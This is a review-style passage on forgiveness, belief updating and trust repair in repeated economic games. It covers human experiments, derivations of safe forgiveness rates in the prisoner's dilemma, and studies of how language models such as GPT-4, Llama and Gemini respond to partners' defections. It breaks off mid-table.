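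The differences were also small. By these estimates, a student with 2.3 more traits than the average student invests about four units less in round five and two or three units more in round eight. The decline with a fair partner is the least certain result, because it met only the looser threshold the researchers had set for such effects (p < 0.10).

### Changing one's mind about a partner

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a player's belief about someone's character. The player multiplies the prior odds, held before seeing the evidence, by how much more likely the evidence is under one possibility than the other.

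Suppose a trustee is either fair or exploitative, and a fair one is three times as likely to make an even split. An investor who sees a 50% chance that the trustee is exploitative lowers it to 25% after one even split. An investor who starts at 95% lowers it only to 86%, and needs three even splits in a row to get below 50%. Both investors update by the same rule, but the more certain one learns more slowly.

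In many Bayesian models, the learning rate falls as a person becomes more certain. A low learning rate may therefore mean that someone feels sure of their opinion, not that they are ignoring the evidence.

Siegel, Curwell-Parry and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder*, tested this with two fictional decision-makers. Each repeatedly chose whether to give another person more painful electric shocks in return for more money, and the "bad" one would do it for less money. Participants predicted each choice, then saw the actual choice and, every third time, rated how nasty or nice the decision-maker was and how certain they felt. The participants were 20 patients with borderline personality disorder who had not had the treatment under study, 23 who had completed it and 106 people without the disorder.

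People without the disorder were less certain about the bad decision-maker than about the good one, and changed their beliefs about the bad one faster. Siegel and colleagues think this helps relationships survive, because someone who is unsure that a partner is bad can quickly revise that opinion if the harm turns out to be accidental. Untreated patients were more certain about the bad decision-maker than the comparison group was, and changed their beliefs about that person more slowly, although the two groups did not differ on average in how nasty they rated the person.

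Treated patients had more flexible beliefs about the bad decision-maker than untreated patients did, although both groups had similar expectations before they saw any choices. The treatment, a democratic therapeutic community, teaches cooperation within a group. It may have made the patients' beliefs more flexible, but the researchers did not test anyone both before and after it. People who found the programme unhelpful could also leave, so those who finished may have been more flexible from the start.

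*Differential Valuation and Learning From Social and Nonsocial Cues* (Fineberg, Leavitt and colleagues, 2018) used a different task and found slow learning about advice. In the study, 20 women with the disorder and 23 without it chose between coloured cards 290 times. An adviser, whom they had met and believed to be another player, suggested which card to pick, but a computer controlled the advice. The advice was reliable at first, then changeable, and finally mostly misleading.

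The patients gave the advice more weight than the comparison group did, but they learned about its reliability more slowly in all three phases. People usually learn faster when their surroundings become less predictable. The patients' learning rate for the cards rose less than half as much as the comparison group's, and their learning rate for the adviser barely rose at all. Fineberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the patients already expected people and events to be unreliable, so a change did not surprise them, but the study did not measure those expectations. The two groups ended with similar scores, so slower learning did no visible harm in this task.

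Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder*, add a reason why people start with different beliefs. Their 50 patients and 53 healthy participants first chose how to divide points with a partner, then predicted a stranger's choices over 54 rounds. In the model that best fitted the healthy participants, they expected the stranger to share their own fairly prosocial preferences. The patients were just as prosocial, but in the model that best fitted them, they started with a neutral expectation of the stranger. This fits the low expectations found in other studies, since a neutral expectation is less hopeful than that of the healthy participants.

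The patients also changed their beliefs less over the 54 rounds and ended up more certain. These firmer beliefs were not necessarily wrong, since the patients predicted the partner about as well (73% correct against 77%, not a statistically significant difference).

### Withdrawal without anger

A firm belief that the trustee is exploitative can end cooperation even if the investor never gets irritated. Suppose an investor expects a fair trustee to return half of the tripled sum and an exploitative one to return a sixth. Sending 20 units would bring back 30 from a fair trustee and 10 from an exploitative one, so investing is profitable on average only if the trustee is more likely than not to be fair. If the investor is 95% sure that the trustee is exploitative, the expected return is 11, so a calm investor who cares only about money will keep the 20.

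The belief then goes uncorrected, because a trustee who receives nothing can return nothing, and the investor never sees the three even splits that would change their mind. The investor withdraws permanently, even if the trustee has become fair. Sending 5 units as a test would lose the investor 2.5 units if the trustee is still exploitative, but would let the investor keep observing how the trustee behaves.

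The prisoner's dilemma does not have this trap, because a player who has stopped cooperating still sees what the partner does in every round. If such a player keeps defecting against a partner who now cooperates every time, a lack of evidence can't be the reason. The player may hold an extremely firm belief about the partner, follow a rule that ignores the evidence, such as grim trigger, or earn more by exploiting the partner.

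Experimenters could separate anger from belief by changing how many good rounds come before the betrayal. In Hula and colleagues' model, a disappointing repayment adds the same amount to a player's irritation whether it follows one good round or nine. After nine good rounds, one disappointing repayment would barely change a Bayesian investor's opinion of their partner, unless the investor thought that partners often change. Neither anger nor belief updating easily explains why some of Abramov and colleagues' students invested more while their partner was cheating them.

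### Measuring the return to a partner

In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, Shah and Pashea (2026) simulate players whose confidence is separate from their beliefs. These agents are not language models. They use active inference, a method in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions both to get the results it prefers and to reduce uncertainty. The agents also track how well they have predicted each partner, and act more decisively when their predictions have been good. A partner who reliably defects therefore increases an agent's confidence just as a reliable cooperator does.

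In the test of forgiveness, an agent chose one of four scripted partners in each of 200 rounds and decided how much to invest. One partner cooperated for the first 80 rounds, was hostile for the next 40, and cooperated again for the last 80. Shah and Pashea measured re-engagement as the share of those last 80 rounds in which the agent chose that partner, and they recorded how long the agent took to return.

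Depending on the agent's settings, re-engagement ranged from 53% to 68% and the average delay before returning from 3.5 to 14.5 rounds. The agents that returned fastest, after 3.5 rounds, chose the partner only 58% of the time, while those with the highest re-engagement took 6.7 rounds to return. The delays exclude runs in which the agent never returned, up to four in every 20, so they make the agents look more forgiving than they were. Average earnings recovered to about their earlier level or slightly above it under every setting, perhaps because an agent could turn to the other three partners.

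### Quantities that could be fitted to any player

All these measures use only a player's moves and what the player could see, so researchers could estimate them for software as well as for people, if the game has the features each measure needs.

| Quantity | What it measures | What the game needs |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | How much the player minds coming out ahead | Chances to take more than the partner |
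| Risk aversion | Extra value placed on money kept | A safe option in every round |
| Planning horizon | How many rounds ahead the player looks | Moves that affect later rounds |
| Starting belief | What the player expects of a stranger | A move before the partner has acted |
| Learning rate | How far one outcome changes that expectation | A partner whose behaviour changes |
| Irritability | The tendency to retaliate without planning | A disappointment after few or many good rounds |
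| Awareness of irritability | Whether the player allows for the partner's anger | A partner who can retaliate |
| Choice consistency | How reliably the player picks the better option | Similar situations that recur |
| Re-engagement and delay | How often and how soon the player returns | A long period of cooperation after the rupture |

Researchers have begun to estimate some of these for language models. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures a model's starting beliefs in a trust game. The method runs chains of responses from nine starting levels of trustworthiness until the chains settle. These beliefs predicted a model's own behaviour better than the alternatives tested, including beliefs taken from human trust games.

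*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) fits the same learning models to people and to language models in a game between a worker and an employer. The parameters include a learning rate and the weight a player gives to its own influence on the partner. With ordinary prompts, simple reward learning fit DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best, but simulations based on it generally failed to reproduce their behaviour. For Gemini, no learning model did better than one that assumed fixed probabilities and no learning. The fits were mostly good with a different prompting method, so the same language model can appear to learn in different ways depending on its instructions.

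## How much forgiveness pays when partners make mistakes

The trust-game studies measured how readily people forgive, but not how much forgiveness is worth. Game theorists can calculate this for the iterated prisoner's dilemma by adding accidental defections and working out how often a player can overlook a defection before partners start to profit from defecting on purpose.

### One accidental defection

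Suppose two players with the same strategy have been cooperating until one defects by accident. The table shows that round and the next three, with the offender's move first (C for cooperate, D for defect). The points follow Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Without the accident, each player would have earned 12 points over the four rounds.

| Strategy | Accident | Next round | Second round | Third round | Offender's points | Injured player's points |
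|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | 10 | 10 |
| Grim trigger | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | 8 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 12 | 7 |
| Always cooperate | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | 14 | 9 |

The tit-for-tat players stop alternating only when one of them makes another mistake. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, both return to cooperation. If the player who was about to cooperate defects, both keep defecting until a third mistake starts the alternation again. When mistakes are rare and the game is very long, the pair spends a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player's average is then:

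¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes earn the same on average as two players who toss a coin in every round. Making mistakes rarer does not raise this average, because the periods of retaliation also last longer. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that any error rate, however low, drastically reduces tit-for-tat's payoff. The loss is smaller in short games. If each player errs in one move out of a hundred, a pair has an 82% chance of finishing ten rounds without a mistake.

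Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation quickly, but only the injured player loses points. The offender earns 5 and then 1, the same total as from two rounds of mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, a player therefore loses nothing by defecting deliberately, and gains on average if there is any chance that the game will end before the round of mutual defection.

Two players using Forgiver, the rule that Pal and colleagues inferred for Claude Sonnet 4, also take turns defecting after one mistake. But any second mistake brings them back to cooperation, so they average 2.75 points per round in a long game.

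The order of moves also matters. If players take turns, two tit-for-tat players both keep defecting after a single mistake, because each copies the other's defection. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, which studies this version of the game, two tit-for-tat players earn an average total of about 105 points each, two win-stay, lose-shift players about 107, and two Forgivers 175.

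### The safe rate of forgiveness

Generous tit-for-tat ends the alternation by forgiving some defections at random. If players forgive a third of defections, cooperation has a one-in-three chance of returning in each round after a mistake, so a mistake leads to two retaliations on average. If they forgive only a tenth, it leads to nine. More forgiveness shortens the retaliation, but it also means that deliberate defection is punished less often.

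In 1992, the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave this rate of forgiveness for generous tit-for-tat:

*q* = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

Each of the two expressions rules out one way of exploiting a forgiving player. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* why these two checks are enough. Against a player who reacts only to the partner's last move, the partner can always do as well as possible with a simple rule based on their own last move. The only such rules that could beat steady cooperation are to alternate between defection and cooperation, or to defect every time.

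A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating gains T − R when they defect. When they cooperate in the next round, they lose R − S if the other player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. The partner therefore gains nothing by alternating as long as (1 − *q*) × (R − S) is at least T − R. Solving for *q* gives the first expression in the formula.

A partner who always defects earns T whenever the other player forgives and P otherwise, an average of *q*T + (1 − *q*)P. This average must not exceed R, so *q* can be at most (R − P)/(T − P). The highest safe rate of forgiveness is the smaller of the two limits.

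| | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 10, 8, 5, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one defection (T − R) | 2 | 2 |
| Loss from one retaliation (R − S) | 3 | 8 |
| Limit set by a partner who alternates | 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 | 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 |
| Limit set by a partner who always defects | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Safe rate of forgiveness | 1/3 | 0.6 |

Suppose each player gets 8 points when both cooperate and 5 when both defect, and when only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. A partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting gains 2 points from each defection but loses 8 if the agent retaliates while the partner is cooperating, so occasional retaliation is enough to deter alternating. A partner who always defects loses only 5 points from each retaliation, because mutual defection still gives them 5. The need to deter this partner therefore limits how often the agent can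 forgive.

Nowak and Sigmund also ran a computer simulation in which strategies competed and successful ones became more common. The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* compare it to Axelrod's tournament, except that each strategy cooperated with one probability after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected. At first, strategies close to always defecting seemed likely to take over. A strategy nearly identical to tit-for-tat then displaced them, and later the strategy closest to forgiving a third of defections replaced it.

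### Why friendly players should not forgive everything

An agent that always cooperates forgives at a rate of 1, which is above the limit in every prisoner's dilemma. The offender in the first table gained two points by defecting accidentally, and a partner who notices such a gain has a reason to defect again.

Among friendly players, the harm from too much forgiveness is slow to appear. When everyone cooperates, a player who would forgive every defection makes the same moves, and earns the same, as one who would forgive a third of them. When players occasionally make mistakes, the unconditional cooperator may even do better. In a long game against a tit-for-tat player, an unconditional cooperator earns close to 3 per round, while two tit-for-tat players average 2.25. People who copy successful strategies would therefore tend to become more forgiving without seeing any harm in their scores.

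Suppose one defector joins a large group in which some members always cooperate and the rest forgive a third of defections. The defector earns 5 points per round from each member who always cooperates and about 2.3 from each of the others. If more than a quarter of the group always cooperates, the defector averages more than the 3 points per round that members earn from each other. The unconditional cooperators have then made defection more rewarding than cooperation, and the members who forgive less also lose points to the defector.

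### How people respond to possible mistakes

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, ran the prisoner's dilemma with 384 people in a laboratory near Harvard. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points so that the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. Defecting changed neither player's score. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. Most players met around ten partners, one after another.

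In the four main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they could not tell whether a partner had defected on purpose. Two other treatments, both with a benefit of 8, had error rates of 1/16 and zero.

The researchers distinguished leniency from forgiveness. A lenient player waits before retaliating, while a forgiving player returns to cooperation after retaliating. A strategy can have either quality without the other:

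| | Retaliates after one defection | Waits for two or three bad rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|
| **Returns to cooperation** | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats |
| **Never returns** | Grim trigger | Lenient grim trigger |

Generous tit-for-tat uses a single probability, *q*, for both leniency and forgiveness. Fudenberg and colleagues measured the two separately. They measured leniency by how often players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, and forgiveness by how often players who had just retaliated cooperated in the next round. The results come from each person's last four games.

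| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Cooperation overall | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The paper also gives a figure of 17% for leniency at a benefit of 3, but both figures are far below those for the larger benefits.

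People were more lenient when a defection might have been an accident, although the difference between error rates of zero and 1/8 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Many wrote afterwards that they had given partners the benefit of the doubt. Players who gave away more money in a dictator game at the end of the session were no more lenient, and Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that leniency was mostly strategic. The possibility of mistakes also mattered for GPT-4, which began to cooperate again after its prompt mentioned that partners sometimes make them, according to *Playing repeated games with large language models*.

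With these payoffs, both limits in Nowak and Sigmund's formula reduce to 1 − cost/benefit, or 50% at a benefit of 4. The 63% leniency in that treatment is above this limit, but a player who remembers two rounds can safely overlook a single defection more often if they respond more harshly to two. Glynatsi and colleagues calculate that such a player can cooperate 75% of the time, on average, when one of the partner's last two moves was a defection, and 50% when both were. These limits apply to endless games without errors, so they are only a rough guide to eight-round games.

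### Which strategies earned most

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated what share of players used each of 20 strategies. They then simulated what each strategy would earn per game against the mix of players in that treatment. The table gives results for an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | Share of players, benefit 8 | Points, benefit 3 | Points, benefit 4 | Points, benefit 5 | Points, benefit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
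| Always cooperate | 6% | −1.3 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 28.1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 20% | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Lenient grim trigger (three bad rounds) | 11% | 1.8 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
| Grim trigger | 4% | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 0.7 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 25.4 |
| Always defect | 23% | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

When the benefit was 4 or more, the highest-earning strategy in use was always lenient. At a benefit of 4, players using that strategy never forgave. They cooperated until two bad rounds in a row and then defected for good. The advantage of forgiving was clearer when cooperation was worth more.

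Whether always forgiving or never forgiving earned more also depended on the benefit. At a benefit of 8, always cooperating earned 5% less than the best strategy in use, and grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, earned 19% less. At a benefit of 4, always cooperating earned 23% less and grim trigger 7% less.

Win-stay, lose-shift would have done badly because it keeps going back to cooperating with partners who always defect. Almost a quarter of the players always defected when the benefit was 8.

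FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication of the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. Success meant finding a significant effect in the same direction, so the result does not confirm the estimated share of each strategy.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. Some programs were extortionate, designed to earn more than the human player, while others were generous and let the human earn more. The generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones because people cooperated with them twice as often (68% of the time, compared with 34%).

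### When the offender makes amends

In the strategies described so far, repair depends mainly on how the injured player responds. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, reanalysed the data from Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment with an additional strategy, Payback, in which repair also depends on the offender. After one player alone defects, the injured player defects until the offender has cooperated once. The offender accepts this loss without retaliating, and both then return to cooperation.

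With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the offender earns 5 and then 0, while the injured player earns 0 and then 5. Each totals 5 points, one fewer than from two rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation returns as quickly as under win-stay, lose-shift, but the injured player is compensated and a player who defects deliberately loses a point. As in coaxing, a player accepts a loss to restore cooperation.

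Bigoni and colleagues estimated that 7 to 17% of players used Payback, depending on the treatment. When they included it, the estimated share of players using tit-for-tat fell to zero in four of the six treatments. The injured player's first response is the same under both strategies, so the estimates depend largely on how offenders reacted to retaliation. Some players who seemed to be playing tit-for-tat may have been making amends.

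### Where the calculation stops applying

To use Nowak and Sigmund's formula, players must know the payoffs, including what the partner gains by defecting. If a player scored 5.5 points instead of 5 for exploiting a cooperator in Axelrod's game, the safe rate of forgiveness would fall from a third to a sixth. A software agent that buys data may not know how much the supplier saves by failing to deliver.

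The formula also assumes a very long game. If Axelrod's game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, then one time in ten it ends before a player can retaliate, and the safe rate of forgiveness drops to about 26%. If the chance of ending is one third, the safe rate drops to zero.

The calculation also covers only one partner at a time. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) simulated groups in which a player's experience with one partner sometimes affected how the player treated the next. When everyone else played tit-for-tat, a single constant defector eventually turned the whole group into defectors. In a group of 25, forgiving a third of defections confined most of the damage to the defector's neighbours. But more forgiveness also raised the defector's income, and the most robust rate of forgiveness fell again when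 experiences carried over very often.

Finally, the mistakes in these models are random and unintended, but a partner who expects others to excuse a first defection can pass off a deliberate one as an accident. Some of Fudenberg and colleagues' players reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partners would blame errors. When the benefit was 5 or 8, defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used. Players in the experiment knew how often accidents happened, but an agent that doesn't know this has to estimate the error rate from the same defections it is trying to interpret.

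## GPT-4 and the partner who defects once

In 2023, Elif Akata and colleagues ran the first well-known test of whether a language model forgives a single defection. The model played a prisoner's dilemma against a short program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. The final version of the paper, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

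Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. The prompt included these payoffs, the game's length of ten rounds and the results so far. The researchers called the two options J and F so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" could not influence the choice, and the model answered with a single letter.

They tested five models from 2022 and 2023, all since replaced by newer ones, so the results are historical. Pal and colleagues have since inferred a more forgiving rule for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how many times in ten rounds each model defected against three scripted partners.

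| Model | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects once | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, when its partner defected, and never cooperated again. It earned 90 points and the partner 10. If it had cooperated throughout, it would have earned 72 and the partner 82. Defecting after the first round therefore earned GPT-4 18 more points and left the partner with 72 fewer.

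Llama 2 and text-davinci-002, by contrast, cooperated in every round even with the constant defector, and earned nothing. Unconditional forgiveness would produce these moves, but so would a bias toward one of the two letters. The researchers had already excluded several smaller models for picking whichever option came first more than 95% of the time.

### Changing the wording

Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's behaviour depended on the particular prompt. They changed the order of the options, labelled them with three different pairs of letters, and paid in points, dollars or coins. GPT-4 and the partner that defected only once both cooperated in at most one round in ten, except in two of the versions that used coins. The researchers also tried two cover stories, explicit goals, longer games and payoffs described in words, and concluded that no single feature of the prompt explained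 the reluctance to forgive. The two exceptions suggest that the wording mattered somewhat.

Such checks apply only to the model tested. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve openly available models through several games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Giving the models the same information in a different form made no clear difference in most of the 71 comparisons, but 8 showed a shift. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A researcher who used only one order could have mistaken this effect for a lasting disposition to cooperate or defect.

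### A grudge or a calculation

GPT-4 may have defected to earn more points. The program cooperated from round two onwards whatever GPT-4 did, so each defection earned 10 points instead of 8. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that constant defection is also the equilibrium strategy when the last round is known. A player that refused to forgive and one that maximized its points would both defect from round two onwards, so the moves alone don't show which explanation is right.

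In a further test, the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds. This rules out the possibility that it defected only because it didn't realise the partner would cooperate again. The result also fits calculation better than a grudge, since this time GPT-4 defected in the first round too, before the partner had done anything to it. Against this partner, defecting in every round earns 95 points, the most any player could get.

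The researchers also told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, an idea they took from the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues. According to the 2023 preprint of *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4 then began to cooperate again in round three. It therefore played the first three rounds as tit-for-tat would, cooperating, retaliating once, and cooperating again after its partner had.

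Calculation alone does not explain this change, because if the last round is known, defecting still earns more in every round, whether or not the partner makes mistakes. GPT-4 may have treated the defection as an accident, and so as weak evidence of the partner's intentions, or it may have taken the mention of mistakes as a hint to forgive.

The games with the constant cooperator are further evidence that GPT-4 was not choosing its moves by calculating the payoffs. It cooperated in all ten rounds, including the last, where defecting would have earned two more points at no risk. In further experiments, GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue, whereas people often cooperate more when they are likely to meet again.

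A fixed rule, grim trigger, fits the original results better than a grudge or careful calculation. It produces exactly the numbers of defections in GPT-4's row of the table and requires neither resentment nor planning. But the two extra tests show that a sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4's behavior to constant defection or something close to tit-for-tat. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 permanently stops cooperating after a defection under one kind of prompt, but weak evidence that it is generally unwilling to forgive.

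GPT-4 could also recognise a partner's pattern without acting on it. In another game, both players scored only if they chose the same option, but each preferred a different one. The partner alternated between the two options. When asked, GPT-4 predicted the partner's moves correctly from round five, but it kept choosing its own preferred option. It began to take turns only when the researchers made it predict the partner's move before choosing.

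The researchers then tried this method with 195 people, who played both games against GPT-4. Making GPT-4 predict first slightly increased mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but had no detectable effect on people's scores.

### A hundred rounds with unreliable partners

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested how Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 respond to different amounts of defection. The models played against partners that cooperated at random, each with a fixed probability between 0 and 1. Each pairing played 100 games of 100 rounds. The prompt included the last ten rounds and an instruction to get as many points as possible in the long run. The researchers also quizzed the models on the rules and the history, and revised the prompt until most answers were right.

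These models are also several generations old, and they differed widely. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with a partner that never defected, but cooperated less than 30% of the time with any other, even one that rarely defected. Its play most resembled grim trigger throughout. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also played most like grim trigger with hostile partners, but their play was closest to a strategy of always cooperating when the partner cooperated more than about 60% of the time.

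Tit-for-tat never defects first, retaliates promptly and forgives afterwards, but no model did all three against the same partner. Fontana and colleagues compared the models with published results on people and judged Llama 3 the most similar. When conditions favour cooperation, people tend to use a mixture of grim trigger and tit-for-tat.

However, the random partners' moves did not depend on what the model did, so forgiving them could not win back their cooperation, and defecting earned more in every round. Llama 3's harshness may therefore have been a sensible response to these partners, just as GPT-4's defections were profitable against its scripted partner.

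Llama 2 also behaved differently in the two studies. In Akata and colleagues' ten-round game, the 70-billion-parameter chat version never defected against a partner that always defected. In Fontana and colleagues' games, the same version switched to steady defection against such a partner after five to ten rounds. The studies used different prompts and sampling settings, which could explain the difference.

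When the prompt contained the whole game instead of the last ten rounds, Llama 2 eventually went back to cooperating with a partner that always defected, and cooperated fully after round 50. Fontana and colleagues suggest that it preferred to cooperate and had trouble using a long prompt. Because the partner never cooperated, Llama 2 was not forgiving a lapse. Someone who saw only the model's rising cooperation rate, without the partner's record, could easily mistake it for repaired trust.

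### Chatbots that could not be coaxed

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) compared early chatbots with people in a trust game. They used the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024, so these results are also dated. The human data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment on testosterone. Both players started each of the six rounds with 12 points. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the receiver got three times the amount sent.

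The researchers estimated how strongly each player responded to the other's last move. The table shows each player's response, in percentage points, after the other player sent or returned a share 10 points higher.

| | Change in share sent | Change in share returned |
|---|---|---|
| People | +14.3 | +3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Bard | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Claude | −2.3 | +1.0 |

People rewarded generous repayments by sending much more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely changed the amount they sent, and Claude sent slightly less. The small responses were also unstable. Bard returned a larger share to more generous senders in the ordinary game, but a smaller share in a version that could end after any round.

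A trustee who tried to coax one of these chatbots would have given up points and gained almost nothing. You could not have seen this problem in the average amounts, because in single-round games the chatbots sent about half their points, as people did.

The design probably understated how responsive the chatbots can be. In each request, the researchers asked a chatbot to play five six-round games against itself, so it never faced an independent partner. They also did not script a betrayal, so the study measured ordinary give-and-take rather than recovery after a betrayal.

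### A betrayal in round six

A more recent test did include both a betrayal and an attempt to make amends. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro play a Cournot game, in which two firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total production rises. A firm's profit in each round was:

profit = own quantity × (15 − total quantity)

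If both firms produce 3.75 units, each earns 28.1. If each considers only its own profit, they end up producing 5 units and earning 25 each. A firm that raises its output to 5.625 while the other stays at 3.75 earns 31.6 and leaves the other with 21.1. The profits have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the firms can cooperate or defect by degrees.

The two agents started at 5 units. One cut its production, the other followed, and by round five both were producing 3.75 units. The experimenters then took control of the second firm.

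| Round | Second firm, set by the experimenters | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (betrayal) | 5.625 | 5.0 |
| 7 (concession) | 2.5 | 3.75 |

The agent responded to the betrayal by raising its output to 5 units, slightly more than the 4.7 that would have earned it most. After the concession, it went straight back to the cooperative level, even though exploiting the other firm's low output by producing 6.25 units would have earned it 39.1 instead of 32.8. This agent repaired cooperation after a brief retaliation, whereas GPT-4 stopped cooperating permanently.

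But Yao and colleagues illustrate only one such run and do not report how often the result recurred. They also did not run a comparison in which the second firm kept overproducing or went back to 3.75 without a concession. The agent might have returned to cooperation anyway, so the run cannot show that the concession was necessary. The timing is also unclear, because the firms were supposed to choose simultaneously, yet the paper describes the agent as reacting to the betrayal within the same round.

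The agent may also have been following instructions. For another game in the paper, the prompt told agents to match a partner's cooperative bids and punish exploitation in the next round. If the prompt in this run was similar, the agent was doing roughly what it was told when it retaliated for one round and then forgave. It would still have had to read the other firm's moves correctly, but we could infer little about how it behaves without such advice.

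Yao and colleagues interpret the run with two weights, one for trust and one for punishment. They try to infer both from a single quantity in each round, so they have to assume one of them. For round six, they assume that trust has fallen to 0 and calculate a punishment weight of 1. For round seven, they report full trust and no punishment, but with full trust and the quantities in the table, their own equation gives a punishment weight of 2. The agent's moves are therefore more informative than the labels of trust and punishment.

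### Human trust models and language models

No published study appears to have fitted Hula and colleagues' model, or a similar model of how people play the repeated trust game, to a language model's choices. Akata and colleagues suggested the trust game as a next step because its graded choices could show how trust and mistrust develop. So far, researchers have fitted parts of such models in other games.

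*LLM economicus?* (2024) used the ultimatum game to estimate guilt, which is also in Hula and colleagues' model, and envy, the dislike of coming out behind. Language models generally scored higher than people on guilt and lower on envy. But the game has no later rounds in which a player could retaliate or make amends.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) came closer by estimating what a model values together with how far ahead it plans and how consistently it chooses, using three games about shared resources and common risks. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with standard tests from economics did not predict those choices consistently, so a separate test of a model's guilt may not predict well how it would treat a partner.

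Fitting the human model would also raise a practical difficulty because copies of one language model given the same prompt behave almost identically, while the people Hula and colleagues compared differed from one another. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, people who gave more weight to their own influence on the partner switched choices more often and earned more. The researchers could not interpret such links within the language model groups because the copies varied so little. Abels and colleagues created variation by giving their models 24 different personas, but the fitted values then partly describe the personas.

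None of these studies estimated irritability. The punishment weight in Yao and colleagues' equations is the nearest equivalent because it rises when a partner breaks cooperation and falls when the partner makes amends. Yao and colleagues derived the equations partly from the agents' written reasoning and did not test them on new games.

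## What five language models do after being exploited

If two agents always cooperate, their games don't show how either would react to a defection. Pal and colleagues paired five models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B) for ten-round games. Each model played once against every other model and once against a copy of itself, for a total of 15 games. When the prompt said the game would last "at least" ten rounds, every player cooperated in every round. When it said exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round, when its partner could no longer respond.

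None of these games contained a defection that a partner could respond to. For their main experiment, Pal and colleagues therefore asked each model directly what it would do on the first move and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They used Axelrod's payoffs and asked each model every question 50 times.

This method also shows what a model does after exploiting its partner, which the experiments with scripted defectors barely tested. However, the model never made the earlier move and was only told that it had.

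| Cooperation | First move | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the partner | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
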